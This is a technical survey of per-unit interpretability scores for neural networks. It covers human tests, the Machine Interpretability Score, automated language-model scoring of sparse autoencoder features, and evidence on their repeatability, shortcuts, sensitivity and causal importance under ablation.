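# Uses of per-unit interpretability scores: steering models, finding spurious correlations and bias, and working with other interpretability methods

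## Units, interpretability scores, and what would make a score useful

A per-unit interpretability score measures how easily a person can tell what one small part of a neural network, such as a single neuron, responds to. The score may come from human volunteers, a program that compares images, or a language model that reads samples of text. Such scores are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by working out what happens inside them.

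Researchers want readable units because they hope to use them. If one neuron in an image classifier responds only to snow, an engineer could change the output by raising or lower the neuron's activation while the model runs, which is called steering. A researcher could also use the neuron to discover that the classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, or include it as a labelled part in a larger explanation of how the network reached some output. Each of these uses requires readable units but may not need a score, since a researcher can also find such units by looking through examples, as much of the published work does.

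### Units and their activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. For an input $x$, a layer of $N$ neurons produces the list $f(x)$, whose $i$-th number is the activation of neuron $i$. In convolutional networks, which have long been used for images, each detector scans the whole image and produces a grid of numbers, one per position, called a channel. Researchers usually average the grid so that each channel also has a single activation per image.

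*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) treats any direction $u$ in the space of activations as a candidate unit, with activation $f_u(x) = f(x)\cdot u$. A neuron is the special case in which $u$ has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. Other choices of $u$ combine several neurons in fixed proportions. The word "unit" covers neurons, averaged channels, fixed directions, and features from a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network meant to rewrite activations in a more readable form.

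To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, called its top-activating examples. Sometimes all of these show a dog's snout, and it seems clear that the unit responds to dog snouts.

### Why many units respond to several things

A unit often has no single clear meaning. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* shows a neuron that fires for images resembling cars and for images resembling cats, with no evident connection between the two. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one coherent thing monosemantic. In language models, polysemantic units are common enough that Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, give them as the reason attempts to interpret neurons directly tend to fail.

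One explanation is superposition. A network may have to represent more properties of its inputs than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlaps rarely cause confusion because only a few properties are present in any one input. However, a single neuron then takes part in many directions.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give another reason why neurons may mix several variables, which applies even when neurons are plentiful. They assume that hidden variables $z$ underlie the data and that the network predicts labels by applying a matrix $U$ to its activations $h(z)$. They prove that if there are at least as many neurons as independent directions in $z$ that matter for the labels, the most accurate network has activations $h(z) = Az$, apart from a remainder that doesn't affect the prediction. The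 data determine only the product $UA$, so replacing $A$ with $MA$ and $U$ with $UM^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the predictions the same but can change the mixture of variables in every neuron. Training for accuracy alone therefore doesn't favor neurons that each represent a single variable.

Some extra pressures do give each neuron a reason to represent a single variable. Zhou and Klindt prove that this happens if the variables are sparse and non-negative, there are as many neurons as variables, activations cannot be negative, and large activations are penalized. In simulations with ten random starts, networks of this kind slowly reached one variable per neuron. Neurons stayed mixed in networks that allowed negative activations and in networks that learned from variables with a different distribution. Real networks meet these conditions only partly at best, which may be why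 most of them contain both interpretable and uninterpretable units, and why a score that distinguishes the two would be useful.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It takes the activations $a$ of one layer and passes them through two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$$

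The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a constant, and sets every negative result to zero (that is all ReLU does). The outcome $c$ is a list much longer than $a$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from $c$: each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and $c_j$ says how much of direction $j$ to add. Training adjusts both matrices to make the following quantity small:

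$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j c_j$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalizes activity in $c$ so that most entries are zero for any given input. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $c$, together with its direction, is a feature, and the set of all features is the SAE's dictionary. The activation of feature $j$ on an input is $c_j$.

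A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $c$. Paulo and Belrose trained four SAEs of this type on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, using 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each SAE had about 32,000 features, of which 32 could be active at once, so it represented each activation vector as a sum of 32 directions.

Theory gives some support to the hope that this works. Zhou and Klindt also study a case in which labels depend on a compressed version of the hidden variables. They prove that the individual variables can still be recovered from the mixed activations if few are active at a time and the compression keeps different sparse combinations distinct. In their simulations, unsupervised dictionary learning recovered the variables with a correlation of about 0.86 when only one was active at a time, but the correlation fell markedly as more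 became active. An SAE feature is therefore a good candidate for a readable unit but isn't guaranteed to be one, and researchers score features for the same reason that they score neurons.

### The human test

The best-established score for vision models began as an experiment on people that Judy Borowski and colleagues published in 2021. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then ran the experiment on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023).

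The experimenters sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled images, by how strongly they activate the unit. They take nine images from the top of the ranking as positive examples, nine from the bottom as negative examples, and one more from each end as query images. A participant sees the negative examples on the left of the screen, the positive ones on the right, and the two unlabelled queries in the middle. The participant must choose the query that activates the unit more strongly, a design psychologists call a forced choice, and rate their confidence on a three-point scale. Choosing between a bicycle and a lake is easy if the positive examples all contain wheels and the negative ones show empty skies, but if the positive examples have nothing visible in common, the participant can do little better than guess.

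The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Participants don't have to say what the unit responds to, so a unit can score highly when people recognise its pattern but could not easily name it.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel required workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to solve at least five practice trials before the main session of 40. The main session also included five obvious trials to catch people who were not paying attention. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit. With real photographs as examples, participants got about 80% right for every network. Synthetic images, which a program optimises to activate the unit as strongly as possible, helped them less.

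In other human tests, participants do more than choose between options. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), they clicked on the part of an image where they expected the unit to respond, and in separate trials wrote a short description of it. These tests measure understanding more closely, but they still need human participants. The 2023 experiment cost at least 12,000 US dollars, or about 16 dollars a unit, and a single modern network has many thousands of units.

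### The Machine Interpretability Score

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participant with a short calculation. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) keeps the examples and queries and automates only the choice. The idea is that a person solves the task by matching each query to the set of examples it resembles, and a program can do the same with a decent measure of resemblance.

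They chose DreamSim as their measure. It passes two pictures through several vision networks and compares the resulting lists of numbers by the cosine of the angle between them. Its developers fine-tuned the networks to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

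Write $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the positive and negative examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the two queries, and $s(q,E)$ for the average similarity between a query and the nine images in a set. The program computes, for each query, how much closer it lies to the positive examples than to the negative ones:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)$$

For a readable unit $\Delta_+$ should come out well above $\Delta_-$. The program therefore takes the difference of these differences and turns it into a probability of answering correctly:

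$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{0.16}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, with zero mapped to 0.5, the level of guessing. Taking a difference of differences helps when the positive examples happen to be pictures that resemble almost anything, because $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ then rise by the same amount and the gap between them does not change.

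A single task is a small sample of what a unit does, so the MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks with different images:

$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i$$

The program builds the tasks from the 200 images that activate the unit most and the 200 that activate it least. From each set, the 180 most extreme images serve as examples, nine per task, and the other 20 serve as queries.

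Here is one task with invented but plausible similarities.

| | Similarity to positive examples | Similarity to negative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive query | 0.62 | 0.30 | $\Delta_+ = 0.32$ |
| Negative query | 0.28 | 0.38 | $\Delta_- = -0.10$ |

The gap is 0.32 − (−0.10) = 0.42. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.63, and the sigmoid of 2.63 is 0.93. A less clear task for the same unit, with a gap of only 0.06, gives 0.59, even though the program still favors the correct answer. If half of the 20 tasks scored 0.93 and half scored 0.59, the unit's MIS would be 0.76. The score therefore depends on the size of the margin as well as on whether the answer is correct.

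The formula above divides the gap by the constant α, but Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel print α as a multiplier, as does the earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). With cosine similarities, multiplication cannot produce the published scores. Each similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 4, and with α = 0.16 the highest possible score is the sigmoid of 0.16 × 4, about 0.65. Yet the paper reports averages between roughly 0.80 and 0.91 for whole models, and 0.99 for the best units. If α divides the gap instead, a gap of 0.74 is enough for a score of 0.99. The text and appendices don't mention division, so it is an inference from the published scores, though it is hard to see what else could produce them.

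The constant is also the only part of the MIS fitted to human data. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tuned it on a random 5% of the units that people had already judged, so that machine scores would span about the same range as human ones. This leaves little room for overfitting to the human judgments used to test the score.

### How well the MIS matches people

Across the units from the 2023 experiment, the MIS and the human score had a correlation of 0.80. The human scores are noisy, so even a perfect measure could not reach a correlation of 1. With 30 answers per unit, a unit with a true score of 0.8 typically scores about 0.07 too high or too low by chance. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel simulated this noise and estimated that the highest achievable correlation was 0.82. By that estimate, the MIS predicts the human scores almost as well as the existing data can show.

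Averaging over all the units of each model raised the correlation to 0.98. Model averages matched human judgments just as well when DreamSim was replaced with either of two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS. On individual units, however, the correlation dropped to 0.70 with DISTS and to about 0.5 with LPIPS. A score can therefore rank whole networks correctly and still be a poor guide to single units, which are what someone who wants to steer a model has to choose.

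They also tested whether the MIS could predict results in advance. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they computed the MIS for every unit that no one had yet judged and picked out the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group averaged 0.63 in one and 0.59 in the other. Then 236 new participants took the forced-choice test on these units and on randomly chosen ones. They did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring units, and in between on the random ones. The correlation between the MIS and their performance was 0.85. This is the strongest evidence for the score, because it shows that the MIS can select units from a large pool before anyone has looked at them. The paper calls the experiment causal because the researchers controlled which units people saw, but they did not alter anything inside the networks.

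The scores are also quick to compute. Scoring every unit of a model took less than an hour on average on one graphics card. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, and they estimate that doing the same with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

All of this evidence concerns images at the extremes of a unit's range, and people do much worse when the queries are less extreme. The MonoSemanticity score, another automated score for vision besides the MIS, measures how similar a unit's activating images are to one another. People's choices agreed with it in 79.0% of cases in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

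### Scores for language models

For language models, researchers mostly use an automated interpretability score, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description, such as "units of measurement". A judge, which is also a language model and may be the same one, uses the description to predict where the unit activates in other passages. The score measures how well these predictions match the unit's real activations. In simulation, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) implements it, the judge estimates the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. Simulation needs a capable model and a lot of computation, so later work often asks the judge only whether a passage activates the unit anywhere (detection) or whether one highlighted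 token does (fuzzing). In *DLM-Scope* (2026), the judge writes the description from marked examples and then picks which unmarked examples should activate the feature, and the score is the accuracy of its picks. All these scores depend on the quality of the description as well as on the unit, so a perfectly interpretable unit will score badly if its description is poor. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted this kind of score to images and found that established SAE metrics correlated neither with it nor with one another.

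Intruder detection needs no description of the feature. Paulo and Belrose show an evaluator five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. They highlight the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting doesn't give it away. The evaluator has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The four activating passages in a trial all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The score averages over all the tenths, so unlike the MIS, it counts weak activations as well as strong ones. On 105 features, human accuracy averaged 64% overall and 78% where activations were strongest. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 correlated with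 the human scores at 0.83 but were mostly somewhat lower. The human evaluators were the two researchers, which is a weakness, although in the paper's 2025 preprint two human labellers who scored the same 40 features agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87.

### What would make a score useful

So far, researchers have mostly used these scores to make comparisons. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared models, kinds of layer and stages of training. GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, scored highest of the 835 models, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. Convolutional and linear layers mostly scored higher than normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Wider layers also scored higher, which is to be expected if superposition comes from a shortage of neurons. In a ResNet-50 that they trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), the average MIS rose sharply to about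 0.93 after the first epoch and then declined.

*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.092) between a network's MIS and the share of its parameters that had been pruned. Zhou and Klindt asked whether interpretable neurons recur across networks. In all twelve pairings of four vision networks, neurons with a higher MIS tended to have a closer match in the other network. The pattern also appeared in language models, but it was weaker.

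Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report findings about networks, but they did not try to steer a model through a high-scoring unit or search for bias. Their introduction says that better understanding might lead to more reliable and fairer models, but no experiment in the paper tests this. Anyone who wants to use a score for a practical task therefore still needs to find out whether it predicts which units work for that task, whether choosing units by score works better than choosing without it, and whether it saves human effort.

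Prediction is the easiest of these to check, by trying a few hundred units with a spread of scores on the task and seeing whether the higher-scoring units succeed more often. The correlation of 0.80 with human answers does not settle this, because it concerns what makes a unit respond, whereas steering depends on what the unit does to the output. A unit could respond to something easy to recognise and still have no effect on the output. The score seems more directly relevant to finding bias, since a person has to recognise the cue that a unit responds to, but even an easily recognised cue can have no influence on the model's decisions.

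Even a real correlation may be of no practical use. An engineer who wants to steer a model towards a topic can already find the units that are active on text about that topic with almost no effort. If picking the most active units works as well as picking those with the best scores, the score adds nothing. A fair comparison gives both methods the same pool of units and the same task, and includes random choice as a baseline. The choice of pool also matters. In nearly all of the 835 vision models, the best units score about 0.95. The models differ mostly at the bottom of the range, where some have a cluster of units barely above 0.5. So a score of this kind may be more useful for removing the worst units than for ranking the good ones, and it would add little if the worst units had already been removed from the pool.

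The MIS saves a great deal of labour in measuring interpretability, but practitioners care about how many hours it saves them in getting from a question, such as whether a classifier relies on the background, to a working answer. Someone still has to look at the selected units, decide what they respond to, and check that changing them has the intended effect. If a score cuts a network's 10,000 units to a list of 500, the gain is large, unless the unit that mattered was a polysemantic one among the 9,500 that nobody looked at.

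## What a high score does and does not tell you about a unit

Cutting 10,000 units to a shortlist of 500 makes sense only if scoring them again would keep most of the same 500, and if the model depends on at least some of them. A high score is a weaker sign of either than one might hope. The evidence on repeatability comes mostly from language models, and the evidence on the model's dependence comes mostly from image classifiers.

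### Whether a second run gives the same score

A feature's automated interpretability score depends on several choices that have nothing to do with the feature: the corpus, the activating passages drawn from it, the language model that writes the description, and how that model words the idea. In July 2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied these choices one at a time for about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It used simulation, detection and fuzzing scores, along with a score called purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations all fall on text that fits the description.

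The study measures repeatability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score from one run to the next. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. An ICC of 0 means that the apparent differences between features are all noise, and estimates can come out slightly below zero. Researchers usually call anything above 0.75 good and anything below 0.5 poor. These are the values for Pythia-160M:

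| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Drawing different passages from the same corpus changes a unit's score a lot, while rewording the description changes it little, except in fuzzing. For every score but fuzzing, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random lists would. This instability is not visible in the averages, as the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the type of SAE, which many papers use these scores to compare, accounted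 for less than 7%.

The corpus results are harder to interpret. A feature that responds to computer code should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia, and that difference would reflect the feature itself. But the scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text.

Averaging over several draws would make some of these scores more reliable. The average of $m$ draws with reliability $r$ has reliability $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$, by the standard formula for repeated measurements, so ten draws would raise the reliability of detection from 0.18 to about 0.7. Averaging would not help simulation, because its ICC across draws is zero and there is no stable difference to recover.

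The MIS seems steadier. It correctly predicted which units new participants would find easy and which they would find hard, which would be unlikely if its ranking were random. But that test compared only units with very high and very low scores, so the order of two units scoring 0.88 and 0.92 may be much less reliable.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. In fuzzing, for instance, the position of the highlighting can reveal the answer without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the passages behind the fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and scores of SAE features. For 500 random features of the language model GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the activating passages were 17-token windows with the strongest activation on the ninth token, exactly in the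 middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is highlighted had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages) of 0.979. The language models that served as judges scored 0.838.

Neuronpedia does not record which tokens it highlighted, so Chen had to reconstruct the highlights from the program's code and infer which version had produced them. If the highlights in non-activating passages actually fell at random positions, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges. A rule that only counts the highlighted tokens scores 0.969 regardless of their positions.

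Chen also proves how much any such rule can achieve. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of highlights in activating and non-activating passages, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A rule that reads only the highlights then has

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr).$$

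If both kinds of highlight were drawn from the same distribution, every rule of this kind would therefore score 0.5, but the paper does not build such a test set.

The judges did not necessarily use the shortcut, since they rarely agreed with the ninth-token rule in the few passages where it gave the wrong answer (16 per judge). The descriptions also carry real information. On ordinary text cut at random positions, the correlation between one commercial model's simulated activations and the real ones was 0.331, and it fell to 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. The same model scored higher on Neuronpedia's passages for 44 of 49 features, but the features ranked fairly similarly on both sets of passages (a rank correlation of 0.73). The shortcut may not explain all of the difference in scores, because the passages also differed in length.

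People can also score above chance on the human test for vision units without informative positive examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reran the test with the nine positive examples replaced by images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because the negative examples still let participants rule out one of the queries. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32's gain over its new baseline is three or four points larger. The MIS also uses the negative examples, through the terms $s(q,E^-)$, so it probably has the same weakness, though the paper did not test this.

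### Features with random directions

Another way to check a score is to apply it to units that should be meaningless. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of their parts at or near their random initial values. One version froze the decoder directions. A softer version let them move but kept their cosine with the starting point at 0.8 or above. A third version froze the encoder, so chance largely determined what each feature responded to, and training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

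The researchers scored 200 of each SAE's 73,728 features by detection, using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. The softly frozen SAEs averaged 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90; guessing would give 0.5. The gap was also small on a test of factual editing, where the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language that Parisians speak. The softly frozen version scored 0.73 and the fully trained version 0.72.

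A detection score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder controls. In the softly frozen SAEs the encoder was free to learn, so their features may well be readable. The SAEs with a frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. The results for the softly frozen SAEs undermine the inference that if a feature is readable, the model uses its direction. This matters for steering, which usually works by adding the decoder direction to the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

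Their experiment with artificial data, where the true directions are known, supports the same conclusion. They built activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions active far more often than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequently active. The fourth recovered 43%.

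Similarly, in vision, Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 had an average MIS above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A unit that fires for blue images is easy to interpret whether or not the network has learned anything.

### Inputs outside the sample

Every score covers only the inputs that the researchers ran through the network, which can make it misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. On questions from the website Quora, its top-activating sentences all asked about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. On sentences from novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had seen only one of these datasets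 would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets of top-activating sentences for random directions in activation space. Across the four datasets, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

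A direction in BERT's activation space can seem to mean different things on different datasets, partly because each dataset occupies its own region of that space. The sentences furthest along the direction therefore lie in a different part of the space for each dataset. Sentences that lie close together also tend to be similar, so the ten furthest along will often have something in common even if the direction itself has no meaning. An interpretability score computed on any one of these datasets could easily have been high. The MIS uses ImageNet, and a unit that scores 0.95 there might respond to something else in medical scans.

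A description can also overstate how reliably a feature activates on the kind of text the description was based on. If a feature's top examples are all harmful requests, they show only that the feature is active on some harmful requests, not on harmful requests in general. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of the new passages that activated it. The method doesn't use a description, so a bad description can't cause a low result.

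In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features the researchers tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the inputs they should respond to, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Human annotators confirmed that the passages generated to test sensitivity were good. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. The score was not misleading for most features, but the researchers had already excluded 79% of their sample, mainly features that were too rare or that stopped firing when the passages were shortened, and the remaining features may be simpler than average. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

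One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, where, for example, a general mathematics feature fails to activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found another cause in SAEs that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each token. It measured how often a feature stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare features, those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, this rate fell on average from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Many of these features score barely above the cutoff, so a small change of wording can let another feature take their place. Features closest to the cutoff stopped activating after paraphrasing in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

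Dictionary size made almost no difference in Huang and colleagues' experiments, whereas an earlier study by Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider SAEs. The two findings may be compatible, since Huang and colleagues' largest dictionary had 12,288 features and the SAEs in the earlier study had up to a million.

### What happens when a unit is removed

Even if a unit's score is sound and its description holds on new inputs, the model may not depend on it. The obvious test is ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation at zero (or at its average) and measuring how much worse the model performs.

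The best-known experiments of this kind predate the MIS and use class selectivity, which measures how far a unit prefers one class of image over the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined it as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on buses and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They ablated units one by one and compared the damage with the selectivity. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. Most of that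 negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation at all. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of how a network works.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Ablating a unit that responded to beds in their scene classifier lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, such losses barely change the average. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Ablating the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while ablating random units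 had a negligible effect.

The two papers agree that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy and a better guide to its effect on the class it harms most. How much better is less clear. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a 2018 review, put the strength of the second relation at only about 0.22, with some selective units critical to a class and many unimportant. For practitioners, the effect on the most harmed class, which Zhou and colleagues chose to measure, is the right measure, because someone who wants to stop a classifier from relying on snow to recognise huskies does not care about its average accuracy over a thousand classes.

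Both papers ablate single units, which can make important units look unimportant. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little harm. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes later work in which ablating many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial after all.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation by changing what networks learn. They added the average selectivity of all units to the training objective, with a constant that could push selectivity up or down. Lowering selectivity improved the accuracy of a ResNet18 by more than two points on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero reduced accuracy by about two points. Raising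 selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tested. These results show that networks can do without selective units, but a network that has learned some may still use them, and someone who wants to steer or repair an existing model has to work with the units it has.

Class selectivity is also only a rough proxy for interpretability. A unit that responds to wheels is easy to interpret, but its selectivity is low because it is active for cars, bicycles and trucks. The closest thing to an interpretability score in these experiments is concept alignment, which Zhou and colleagues measured as the overlap between the region where a unit is active and a human-drawn outline of an object or texture. Removing better-aligned units tended to reduce accuracy more on the class each unit affected most, but the relation was weaker than for selectivity, perhaps because a unit that detects a common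 object contributes slightly to many classes.

### The features that dominate

For SAE features there is newer evidence, which starts from how much of the total activation each feature supplies. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define the dominance of feature $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of all the activation on that input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

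In SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, compared with about 0.06% if activation were spread evenly over a dictionary of 16,000. A plain average of interpretability scores weights all features equally, so it can be high even if the features that appear in nearly every explanation are uninterpretable.

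Zhang and Wang devised a test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). They sort the features by average dominance and sample from each quarter of the list. For each sampled feature, they give a language model the feature's description and three passages, on which its activation is low, medium and high, and ask the model to order the passages by activation. The score is the share of trials in which the order is exactly right, so random guessing would score about one in six. Ordering the passages catches errors that a yes-or-no question misses, such as a description that fits the moderate activations better than the strong ones.

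Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends on the type of SAE. In BatchTopK SAEs, a popular type, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference. Dominant features are only slightly less readable on average, though in some SAEs the gap is large enough to matter.

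The most dominant features are also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the whole dictionary. Some near-duplicates are active in different contexts but have nearly the same effect. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and the two were active together only seven times. When the researchers added each direction to the model where neither feature was active, both raised the probability of the same target word by similar amounts. Ablating one such feature would understate the effect of the shared direction because the other feature would remain.

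A feature can supply much of the activation in one layer while later layers make little use of it, so a dominant feature isn't necessarily important. Zhang and Wang sometimes treat dominance as importance, although they say that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use.

### Readable units and accurate models

Across the 835 vision models that Zimmermann and colleagues scored, average MIS tends to fall as ImageNet accuracy rises. One might expect the reverse if networks relied mainly on readable units. The paper's text gives a Pearson correlation of −0.5 and a rank correlation of −0.55, while its figure gives −0.54 and −0.59, a difference too small to affect the conclusion. The decline in MIS after the first epoch of training fits this pattern. The researchers suspect that networks begin with simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to read, and later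 replace them with more complex ones that classify better.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026) concluded instead that interpretability and performance are unrelated, but the two studies used very different methods. The earlier one used a program to score every neuron and channel outside the first and last layers. In the later one, 377 people judged SAE features from the final representation of six vision transformers, using the clicking and description tasks. For each of 559 images, the later study selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction, so it measured the readability of features that the model was using.

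With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for clicking, −0.60 for how well descriptions fitted the images, and −0.48 for how far people's descriptions agreed. None is significant, but all are close to the −0.55 found in the larger study. On a test of grouping the parts of an object together, the correlations were near zero. The human study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the trade-off on ImageNet.

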